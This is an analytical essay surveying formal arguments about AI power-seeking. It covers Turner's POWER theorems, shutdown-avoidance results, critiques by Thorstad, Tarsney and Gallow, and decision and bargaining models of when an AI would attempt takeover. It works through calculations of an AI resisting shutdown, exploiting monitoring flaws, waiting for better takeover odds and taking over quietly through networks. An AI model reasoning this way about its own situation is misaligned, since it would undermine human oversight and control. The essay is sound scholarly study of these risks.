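Several steps can raise POWER more than one step can. Over k steps with certain outcomes, the increase is at most (1 − γᵏ) times the range of rewards. At γ = 0.99, a hundred steps could raise POWER by up to 63% of that range, because an agent that discounts the future this heavily gives little weight to rewards a hundred steps away. At γ = 0.9999, the limit is only 1%. If a farsighted agent knows its world and plans perfectly, its POWER already includes nearly everything it can be sure of getting. The only large changes still possible are losses, so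 the theorems are mainly about retaining power.

The theorems can still apply to an act of taking. If the passwords are available only tonight, an AI that ignores them permanently loses whatever it could have done with them, so a theorem about keeping options open may support taking them. If they will still be there tomorrow, the AI loses very little by waiting. Whether the theorem supports taking them depends on whether the opportunity will disappear, not on whether taking them is theft.

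Turner and colleagues also show that the action that seeks less POWER can be best for most goals. In one example, an agent can move to a place from which it can reach three outcomes, or to one from which it can reach only two of them. POWER is 0.75 at the first and 0.667 at the second, yet moving to the second is best for two thirds of random reward functions. Turner illustrated this on AXRP with a teleporter that can reach everywhere on Earth except one spot. Someone could spend a moment upgrading it to reach that spot too, but most people want to go somewhere else and would leave at once. If gaining extra power takes even a little time, then for most goals an agent may have no reason to acquire it.

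### Chance, ignorance and limited skill

POWER can rise in one step by chance, but a farsighted agent's POWER cannot rise on average. Suppose an agent has only one move, which sends it to the right room with 10 percent probability and otherwise switches it off. Its POWER before the move is 0.1 × 0.667 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.517. Its POWER rises by 0.15 if it reaches the room and falls by 0.017 if it is switched off. The average change is zero because the agent's POWER before the move already included the chance of reaching the room.

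Ignorance makes a larger difference. Some policy would have you choose the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say you have the power to win the lottery. An appendix to the paper therefore defines a version of POWER that uses the best policy an agent knows instead of the best policy that exists.

The appendix describes an agent with an astronomically large number of possible actions. Half lead left, to a place where it can easily reach either of two outcomes. The other half lead right, where nearly every action produces a third outcome, but one action produces a fourth and another a fifth. With the same uniform rewards as before, the agent's POWER under the revised definition is 0.5 if it acts at random. Once it learns how to reach the three easy outcomes, its POWER rises to 0.75, even though it hasn't moved. If it learned how to reach all five, its POWER would be 0.833.

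Ignorance also changes which action counts as power-seeking. With unlimited knowledge, the agent would have more POWER on the right, where it could reach three outcomes, but while it doesn't know the two special actions, it has more usable power on the left. Usable power is much closer to what people usually mean by power. An AI that could in principle break into the grid, but doesn't know how, gains usable power when it finds the method. It may gain more when it succeeds, if it couldn't count on success beforehand.

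### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli show that the theorems do not require perfect planning, which matters because no real AI system finds the optimal policy for a complicated task. The counting argument requires *retargetability*, meaning that changing the settings of a decision-making process, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that for every setting that leads to outcomes in set A, there are *n* reshuffled settings that lead to set B, with no overlap between them. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A; in the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2.

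Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it. An agent that chose its final screen by reward would therefore leave the room under most reward functions. An agent that picked a final screen at random and then found a way to reach it would usually leave too. But an agent that pressed buttons at random would probably not get out. Turner and Tadepalli compare the last two agents to someone driving to a random destination and someone turning the steering wheel at random.

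The argument also fails for weak learners. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room, so no reward placed outside can affect what it learns. GO-EXPLORE, a later algorithm that explores much better than DQN, is probably easy to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that AI training methods will generally become easier to redirect as they improve, since a useful method can train agents for many tasks. In 2022, they thought existing agents of this kind posed no danger because they could not learn the complicated actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes.

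The theorem compares the sizes of two sets of outcomes and does not require the player to acquire power. Leaving the first room looks like acquiring power, since the player collects keys and swords on the way, but this matters only because the player can reach most outcomes by going out and getting things. Turner thinks the real world is similar, and that an AI could bring about most possible outcomes only after gaining a great deal of power. If he is right, the theorem gives some support to the fear of acquisition, but his claim about the world is a premise that the theorem does not prove. Turner and Tadepalli also list cases where their results do not apply or should not worry anyone, such as an AI that already shares human interests or one whose decisions cannot be redirected.

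### Goals that fit the training

Reshuffling all the rewards produces many goals that training would have ruled out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit what an agent did in training. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Getting the coin and reaching the end are both goals that fit what the agent did. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

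Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in an unfamiliar state where it can either shut down or carry on. Training gave it no information about the rewards of unfamiliar states, so swapping those rewards produces another goal compatible with its training. In their model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of a state the agent could revisit produces a goal that favours avoiding shutdown, because the agent can then collect the large reward repeatedly by staying on. If there are *n* suitable states to swap with, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. That is at least half the goals with one such state and at least 90 percent with nine.

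This theorem is about retaining power, since the agent is already running and doesn't need to gain anything. The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. The agent must learn a goal, and each goal compatible with its training must be equally likely. The agent must also care enough about the future, face a finite world without negative rewards, and be unable to return to any state it knew in training.

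Turner objected to the assumption that a learned goal is like a random choice among the goals that fit the training. He had studied a network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, it tended to go to that corner and search harder for cheese once there. A randomly chosen goal would almost never lead to this behavior, because it could assign any value to the new positions. Krakovna replied that her argument did not need to predict exactly what the network would do. Motives like those Turner described might still make power useful. That is plausible, but the 90 percent figure depends on choosing goals at random, so it can't be applied to a network whose goals develop in some other way.

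### Other people's power

An agent that stays switched on has not necessarily harmed anyone. The theorems do not prove that it will disempower others, which is the part of the argument that matters most for catastrophe. Turner and colleagues conjecture that farsighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER disempower others.

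Filan pointed out that power is not always zero-sum. If he invents a computer and sells copies, both he and his customers can do more than before. Turner replied that people already compete hard for power, so many of the straightforward ways for an AI to gain it would probably involve taking it from someone else. He acknowledged that he had no formal account of the general case.

He and Jacob Stavrianos did have a preliminary result for games in which the players' scores add up to a constant. The players' powers add up to the same constant if each is already making the best response to the others, and to more if they are playing badly. Two poor chess players each have the power to win, because each could beat the other's actual moves by playing perfectly. When one of them improves, the other loses some of that power without losing any pieces. An AI could similarly reduce what people are able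 to do by getting better at competing with them, without acquiring any of their resources.

Turner also mentioned an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that deals with resources directly. The agent's goal in this model is a sum over different regions of the universe. Even if the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, it can use that region's resources to improve another. The model comes closer to an argument that an agent would take resources, but it assumes more about what the agent wants.

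### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that even if the theorems are correct, they don't supply the missing premise that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A theorem about shutdown supports only a later step in the argument, by explaining why people couldn't switch off an agent already trying to do this. He calls this "premise shifting". Being well placed to achieve one's goals is also compatible with having benign goals, such as saving the whales. Thorstad adds a point from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that an agent that likes to keep its options open may not want to get rid of people, since it would then have fewer agents to interact with.

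I find no answer to this question in the theorems for an AI that starts with little power, but the answer matters less for an AI that already controls something vital.

A flawed system that runs the power grid can do harm without seeking more power, but the theorems do not show how far it would go to avoid being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise argues that getting from instrumental convergence to catastrophic resistance requires substantial further assumptions.

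Thorstad also doubts that the threat would last, because designers could easily fix it by changing the environment. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state it might do something like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of both rooms at the junction, and by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. With a hundred states to stay in and uniformly random rewards, Dreamland would be the best choice about 97 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the single off state.

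The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic but points out that this reply gives up the counting argument. If a hundred dream states are worth no more to the agent than one off state, we can predict little about what it will do by counting states. A defender could answer that real goals concern things like money or territory, which vary a lot outside Dreamland and hardly at all inside it. That seems to me true of many goals, but it is an assumption about what agents want.

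Tarsney notes that results that need substantial assumptions of this kind give only limited support to instrumental convergence as Bostrom meant it. Turner made a related point on the AXRP podcast. If goals can depend on an agent's entire history of actions and observations, then in a deterministic world as many goals favour going left as going right. The tendency to seek power appears only when goals are more restricted, for example when they depend on observations alone.

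Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts only on the goals it actually has, not on reshuffled versions of them. An agent that values being off at 3, the left room's states at 2 and the right room's at 1 will shut itself down. Most reshuffled versions of its values would keep it on, but the theorems matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of those versions. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100, and it isn't just luck that those values aren't swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more reshuffled versions that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

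Krakovna and Kramar offer the best available reply, because they reshuffle only the rewards that training left undetermined. An agent might easily have learned different values for a truly unfamiliar situation from the same experience. But they assume all those values are equally likely, while Thorstad expects an intelligent agent to carry over what it has learned about right and wrong. They therefore disagree about how training generalizes, and counting goals cannot settle that.

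### Turner's later view

Turner was cautious about the theorems early on, telling AXRP in 2021 that the paper alone should not significantly change anyone's estimate of the risk from real AI, since it covers optimal agents that can observe everything about their world. He later became much more critical. One critic had argued that an optimal policy is less like skill than like a cheat sheet with the right answer for every situation, and that studying it would mislead people about real agents. Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring him was a serious error.

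In his exchange with Krakovna, Turner wrote that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the work and sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both papers. He complained that they encourage the same confusion of rewards with goals that he warns about in his older posts. He has not disowned the mathematics, and thinks the theorems reveal something about agents that choose between plans by how well the results serve an internal goal. He considers the paper with Tadepalli more relevant to real systems than the original, but none of the theorems addresses whether training produces such agents.

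## Does the power an AI already has make it more likely to seek the rest?

An AI that runs the national grid could take over the telephone network more easily than a chatbot could, because telephone exchanges need electricity, but that doesn't show it is more likely to try. If having power does make an AI more likely to seek more, holding power and acquiring it are hard to separate as causes of catastrophe, because each gain leads to the next. However, a system that has already met most of its goals might have less reason to take risks to gain more power.

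### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad objects that agents don't always pursue what is useful to them, and so separates the claim that something such as power would be useful to many agents (*Goal Realization*) from the claim that they would pursue it (*Goal Pursuit*). The argument for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity (*Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*). Most people pursue money in the sense that they want their salary every month, but far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

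In his bank example, he could get away with the robbery and still wouldn't do it. He already has all the power the crime requires, so having more wouldn't change his decision. It would make a difference to someone who stays honest only for fear of being caught. An observer might not be able to tell the two apart until the second person could also get away with the robbery.

An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough to make an AI willing to disempower people. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In *rapid swamping*, it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. Rapid swamping depends on how much power the agent has, because power determines how much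 it can achieve. An agent might not consider a thousand paperclips worth a war, but it might consider a solar system full of them worth one.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce either kind. He discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with this aim, and asked whether it would consider the plan. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models take instructions less literally than the agents in older thought experiments, but it is weak evidence about a system that could carry out the plan, since GPT-4o lost nothing by refusing in a conversation.

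### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence and tries to establish how much of it is true. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. Each branching point is either a choice by the agent or a chance event, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice, so it determines a *lottery*, a list of each outcome's probability. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries from the first.

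The agent chooses the branch that offers the lottery with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To represent our ignorance of its goals, Tarsney assigns values to the outcomes at random. He assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no pattern of values is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. He then proves how such an agent would choose between two positions, for different meanings of "a wider range":

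| The stronger position has more power by | What this means | How the random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the weaker position does, and others too | More likely to choose the stronger position |
| Interiority | It extends the weaker position's range in every direction | Certain to choose the stronger position |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after swapping the names of some outcomes | At least as likely to choose the stronger position |
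| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after swapping the names of some outcomes | More likely to choose the stronger position |

Someone with a bus pass and a car has more power by inclusion than someone with only a bus pass. The car is worth nothing to a person who would take the bus anyway, so inclusion makes the more powerful position a likely choice but not a certain one. Interiority is a stricter condition, but money and computing power come close to meeting it because they help with almost any goal. Survival usually gives an agent more power than death, at least by inclusion, because a dead agent has only one lottery over outcomes, and it could have produced roughly the same lottery alive by doing nothing.

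Permuted inclusion gives the weakest result. Suppose going up leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the names of A and B, the lottery from going up becomes one of the two available from going down, so going down gives more power. But an agent that prefers A to B will go up, and one that prefers B to A will go down. If the agent's values are random, these two preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make going down more likely.

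Many positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and face equal chances of the other three. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, where it gets something good for certain instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes prefers the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses this kind of case to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict even which of two positions a random agent is at least as likely to choose.

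The ranking is much more useful near the top. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be better for any goal. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the lotteries available to an agent changes its expected utility only slightly. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be much less predictive in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up a quiet life.

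The power an agent already has has two effects on whether it seeks the rest. An agent with very little power has no good chance of getting the rest. But any gain in power by inclusion leaves the agent's prospects at least as good as before, whatever its goal, so it has less to gain from absolute power. Tarsney allows for this when he says that most agents will be tempted to seek absolute power unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it would require them to give up a lot.

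Like the theorems about POWER, his results are not about harm to others. If friends ordering pizza would all accept any topping that anyone suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza without anyone losing power.

### Gallow's doubts

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also asks what an agent with random desires would do, and finds less to worry about. Like Thorstad, he doesn't think agents will pursue everything useful to them. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. He complains that people who say an AI "will be incentivised" to gain something often show only that it would be useful to have. An AI that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, because that would delay the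 milk.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that the costs of gaining power would be much lower for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the AI's desires. This is a good answer for a cost like having to lie, which depends on whether the agent dislikes lying. It is less convincing for the risk of failure, which a more capable agent can usually reduce, no matter what it wants.

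Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources or power. Bias here means only that the agent is more likely to choose an act than if it picked from its options at random, so with ten options, an 11 percent chance would count. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow accepted that the biases can conflict, and said he had no idea which would be stronger in a case a reader raised. They might conflict over a bid for power, which could open up many choices but leave a great deal to chance.

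The bias towards more choices is close to what Tarsney calls power by inclusion, so he and Gallow disagree partly about what the word "power" means. Gallow thinks that having more choices isn't the same as having power in any natural sense, and that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then of course it is useful, but so are trivial things like birthday candles if getting them requires no sacrifice. Tarsney answers that his results also apply when gaining power means giving something up. An agent that could extend its range of lotteries in every direction would accept some risk of a bad outcome to do so, provided the risk was small enough. That is a real prediction, but it covers both an agent that would accept only a one-in-a-million risk and a very different one that would accept a one-in-three risk.

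### What has to be true for an AI to try

Carlsmith lists three groups of conditions for an AI to go rogue, in the sense of seeking or keeping power in ways nobody intended.

The agency prerequisites are that the AI can make and carry out plans, that its behaviour in the case at hand comes from planning, that it sticks to its plan, and that it considers going rogue. The motivation prerequisites are that it cares about outcomes in the world and does so over a long enough period to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to benefit from hacking into more computers.

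The incentive prerequisites concern whether going rogue would be the AI's best option overall. Carlsmith compares the AI's chance of success with how much it wants the power (ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it (inhibition), how much it wants to avoid trying and failing (failure aversion), and how good its best alternative is (satisfaction). If an employee thinks she has an even chance of getting away with hacking her company's payment system, whether she tries depends partly on how much she likes her job.

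Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that roughly meet the first two groups of conditions, because a good assistant has to plan and care about results. He finds the argument about incentives much less clear, even for superintelligent agents. He thinks the classic arguments avoid this difficulty by focusing on an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI needs only a slight preference for having taken over, because its aversion to failure hardly matters when success is almost certain, and it can probably find a path that its inhibitions don't cover. For example, an AI with a strong aversion to lying might mislead people in ways it doesn't class as lying.

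The classic argument that AIs will seek power begins with an AI that already has an enormous amount of it. Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would have such an advantage if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. But he doesn't think it obvious, because many slightly weaker AIs would exist by then, and some of them could help people guard against the strongest. He finds it harder to see how people could avoid what he calls global vulnerability, where they stay in control only because their efforts to restrict AIs succeed or because the AIs choose not to take over.

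### When more power tips the balance

Carlsmith's factors can be reduced to two numbers, the probability *p* that a takeover attempt would succeed and the value *u* to the AI of not trying. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI and a failed one 0, then trying is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* on average. The AI tries when *p* is greater than *u*.

The value of *u* depends on how the AI values success and failure, as well as on how pleasant it finds its present situation. Suppose it values success at 100, leaving things alone at 60 and failure at 0, so that *u* is 0.6. If it dreaded failure and valued it at −100, *u* would rise to (60 + 100)/(100 + 100) = 0.8. An inhibition that took 25 points off the value of success would also raise *u* from 0.6 to 0.8, since 60/75 = 0.8.

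| The AI's position | *p* | *u* | Does it try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little power | 0.3 | 0.6 | No |
| More power, useful mainly for a takeover | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes |
| More power, useful mainly without one | 0.9 | 0.95 | No |

The AI's chance of success triples in both of the stronger positions, but it tries in only one of them because its peaceful prospects improve more in the other. Knowing about a flaw in the monitoring system raises *p* but has little effect on *u*. A secure right to own property might raise *u* more. Most kinds of power raise both, just as the employee who becomes finance director can steal more easily but has a better salary to lose.

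Matthew Barnett, a commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argued that *u*, the value an AI places on its best peaceful alternative to takeover, could be high even for an AI that doesn't share human values. Such an AI could sell its labour, grow rich and buy a huge number of paperclips without fighting anyone. Other AIs might join people in resisting a takeover, and wars waste resources. Barnett added that as takeover becomes easier, its benefits compared with compromise can also shrink. Another commenter guessed that a misaligned AI would have a *u* very close to zero, because its values would have almost no overlap with ours. If *u* is 0.02, even a 5 percent chance of success is enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

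Both could be right about different AIs, and the disagreement can't be settled without knowing what the AI wants and what people would let it have. The second commenter also expected such an AI to look for plans that seem harmless but give it an advantage. This is a serious problem for the simple comparison, because *u* can be high when the AI is waiting for a better chance to take over. Suppose an AI values permanent peace at only 0.2 but expects to have a 0.6 chance of taking over if it waits a year. Leaving things alone today is then worth about 0.6, so the AI declines a 0.3 chance of taking over now even though it isn't content.

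### Modest and open-ended goals

The rule that *p* must exceed *u* means that an AI tries to take over when its chance of failing is smaller than the share of possible success it still lacks. For an AI with a modest goal, this share can be tiny. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* discusses Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has. If the AI is already 99.9 percent sure that it has made one, it has a reason to take over only if its chance of failing is below 0.1 percent. Carlsmith observes that a 1 percent chance of being shut down and losing the paperclip would make the plan much less appealing.

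More power could lower the risk of a failed takeover below 0.1 percent. But the AI could also use a little of that power to get a better camera and become 99.999 percent sure that it had met its goal, and then a takeover would have to be even safer to be worth trying. Other motives can also raise *u*. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a paperclip and spend the next week with their family. Taking over the world would mean a month away from home, so they would probably settle for being slightly less sure about the paperclip. An AI with modest goals therefore tends to be satisfied with what it has unless taking over would mean giving up almost nothing, as the classic argument assumes.

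Now suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and twice the resources would always bring it twice the paperclips. If it securely controls 1 percent of the world's resources, leaving things alone is worth about 0.01 of a complete takeover, so it will risk everything it has for a 2 percent chance of taking the rest. Each further gain raises *u* only in proportion to its share, so whether the AI becomes more likely to seek the rest depends on how quickly its chance of winning rises.

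Nobody knows how an AI's chance of winning a fight would depend on its resources, but an invented formula shows that the temptation to fight need not rise steadily as those resources grow. Suppose the AI's odds of winning are the square of the ratio of its resources to everyone else's, so that twice the resources gives odds of four to one. Suppose also that fighting destroys a tenth of all resources and the loser keeps nothing.

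| AI's share of resources | Chance of winning | Value of trying | Value of leaving things alone | Does it try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | No |
| 60% | 69% | 0.62 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 90% | 99% | 0.89 | 0.90 | No |

This AI tries to take the rest only if it already has between about 56 and 89 percent of the world's resources. Below that range it would probably lose, and above it, the fighting would destroy almost as much as the AI could win. The range would widen to any share above half if the fighting destroyed nothing, and would disappear if the fighting destroyed a fifth of everything. An AI with an open-ended goal is therefore more dangerous when it can take over with little destruction, and a quiet takeover through computer networks might destroy far less than a war.

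### A model of confrontation

These calculations assume that an AI that leaves things alone can keep what it has. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, drops that assumption. In this model, an AI earns one unit of reward at each step while it is running. People shut it down permanently with a fixed probability at each step, written *q* here. The AI can instead confront them, at a one-off cost *C*, after which nobody can ever shut it down. With discount rate γ, the two choices are worth:

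Leaving things alone = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − q))

Confronting = γ / (1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, leaving things alone is worth 50.25 and confronting people is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore confronts people if *C* is less than 48.75, or about 49 steps' worth of reward. For a less patient AI, with γ at 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown per step, the threshold is about 3.7.

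This threshold applies to *C* rather than to the probability of success, because Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. To compare it with the earlier rule, suppose that confrontation succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise ends in immediate shutdown. In the first case, the AI tries when 99*p* − *C* is greater than 50.25. If *C* is 0, *p* must exceed about 0.51, which is the value of *u*. If *C* is 20, *p* must exceed about 0.71.

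Several of the model's other assumptions may make confrontation look more likely than it is. The chance of shutdown never changes, so the AI can't earn people's trust by behaving well. Saklakov also writes that almost all reward functions would lead an AI to avoid shutdown, citing a theorem by Turner and colleagues, but they proved this only for most reshuffled versions of a reward function. An aligned AI never confronts anyone in the model, but only because Saklakov represents alignment by making *C* so large that confrontation can't be worthwhile.

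In this model, power that people can't take back makes an AI less likely to seek the rest. The AI earns the same reward per step before and after a takeover, so it can gain only safety from shutdown, and its incentive to take over grows with its risk of being shut down. With no penalty for trying, *u* is about 0.09 when the chance of shutdown is 10 percent per step, and about 0.92 when it is 0.1 percent. If nobody could ever shut the AI down, leaving things alone would be worth 100 and confronting at most 99, so it would have no reason to take over.

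That conclusion depends on the AI having nothing else to gain. Suppose a takeover would double its reward per step, as it might for an AI that wanted ever more paperclips. Success would be worth 198, while not attempting a takeover would still be worth 100 to an AI that nobody could shut down. Its *u* would be about 0.505, so with a 51 percent chance of success it would try to take over, provided the attempt itself didn't reduce its reward.

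## Is the danger greatest while power is shifting?

In the calculations so far, only the AI made a choice, between a takeover and leaving things alone. But people can start a fight too, and they have most reason to do so when they are still ahead and expect to fall behind. If conflicts begin this way, the dangerous time is when the difference in power is changing, and even a large difference can be peaceful if it stays steady.

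The idea that shifts in power are dangerous goes back to Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. In the modern version, a power shift is any change in the relative power of two parties, whoever causes it. An AI system might grow stronger because it stole computing power or because its developers trained a better version. People who expected to lose their advantage would have the same reason to fight in either case.

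### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful settlement should leave both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two sides dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

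More generally, suppose that side A would win with probability *p*, and that war would cost the two sides *c*(A) and *c*(B), measured as shares of what is at stake. Both then prefer any peace that gives A a share between *p* − *c*(A) and *p* + *c*(B). This bargaining range exists however unequal the sides are, so A's strength gets it better terms but gives it no reason to fight. If A had an 80 percent chance of winning the $100, for example, war would be worth $60 to A and nothing to B, so both would gain from any split that gave A more than $60 and B something.

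Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling and that the sides can divide whatever they disagree about. He thinks rational leaders could then fight for two reasons. One is that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff. If both sides were certain of winning the $100, each would expect $80 from war and no split could satisfy both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how well the Japanese army could fight. But the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work.

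The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a party gaining power cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms later. This can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other.

### Promises from a side that is getting stronger

A party in decline may start a preventive war because its odds will be worse later. Fearon points out that it may do this even if it never expects the other side to attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without invading anyone, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise not to.

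Suppose people and an AI are dividing a future worth 1, of which 0.1 comes today and 0.9 later. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner would take everything. People would win a war today with probability 0.7, so fighting now is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to them. If they wait, they keep all of today's 0.1 and later get a share of the remaining 0.9 equal to their probability of winning at that point.

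If their odds will fall to 0.2, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so people fight. If their odds will fall only to 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, so they wait. They fight if their odds will fall below about 0.56.

When people's odds of winning are heading for 0.2, both sides would still prefer some deals to war. Fighting now is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the AI, so a deal that gave people 0.65 and the AI 0.35 would be better for both. But once the AI was stronger, it could fight for the remaining 0.9 with an 80 percent chance of winning. That would be worth 0.72 − 0.1 = 0.62, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.35. People can see this in advance, so the offer doesn't stop them from fighting.

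Suppose that people's chance of winning a war has been 0.2 for a long time and will stay there. People get 0.1 from war and 0.2 from peace, while the AI gets 0.7 from war and 0.8 from peace. Nobody fights, but people keep only a fifth of the future. The shift in power determines whether there is a war, but not how much people keep, which depends on their level of power.

Whether the war or the peaceful settlement is the catastrophe depends on what one fears. A war could kill huge numbers of people without leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment. In the example, fighting gives people a 70 percent chance of keeping everything, while the settlement guarantees them a fifth, which might be too little to influence what happens. Someone worried mainly about disempowerment could reasonably find the settlement more alarming.

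### How large and how fast

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition under which no deal can prevent a fight:

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what the rising side and the declining side could each secure by fighting, B is the total value to be divided, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the growth in what the rising side could secure from one period to the next. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting.

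In the example, the surplus is 1 − (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.2. If people's odds will fall to 0.2, the AI's value of fighting rises from 0.2 to 0.62. That increase of 0.42 is more than the surplus, so war is unavoidable. If people's odds will fall only to 0.6, the AI's value of fighting rises to 0.26, and peace is possible. Whether people choose peace depends on the terms they expect. The table gives the value to them of waiting under three sets of terms. Fighting now is worth 0.6 to them.

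| People's later odds | AI drives the hardest bargain it can | People's share equals their odds | AI makes the most generous offer it would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 (fight) | 0.28 (fight) | 0.38 (fight) |
| 0.5 | 0.45 (fight) | 0.55 (fight) | 0.65 (wait) |
| 0.6 | 0.54 (fight) | 0.64 (wait) | 0.74 (wait) |
| 0.7 | 0.63 (wait) | 0.73 (wait) | 0.83 (wait) |

If people expect the AI to bargain ruthlessly, they will fight even if their odds of winning would only fall from 0.7 to 0.6. A reputation for generosity helps when the shift is moderate, but it can't prevent a war when people's odds will fall below about 0.44, because the AI would then have no reason to keep the promise people need in order not to fight.

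Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so the speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If war destroys a fifth of everything, very patient parties will fight when the odds of winning change by more than 25 percentage points from one period to the next. Powell also describes Fearon's result on bargaining over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small concession changes the odds only slightly, the two sides never fight, because the rising side asks for a little more each time, just as much as the other side will accept. Bargaining can break down when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply.

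Slow change therefore lowers the risk of war, but it doesn't obviously leave people better off in the end. They could hand an AI control of one system after another, never lose enough at any step to justify a fight, and still finish with the same fifth of the future.

The theory also assumes that winning solves the problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the standard account doesn't explain how fighting would make the rising side's promises believable. The objection is serious for AI because destroying one system would not destroy the knowledge of how to build another. If victory secured only 0.4 of the future, because another laboratory would soon train an equally strong AI, fighting would be worth 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.18. People would then do better to wait, even with their odds falling to 0.2.

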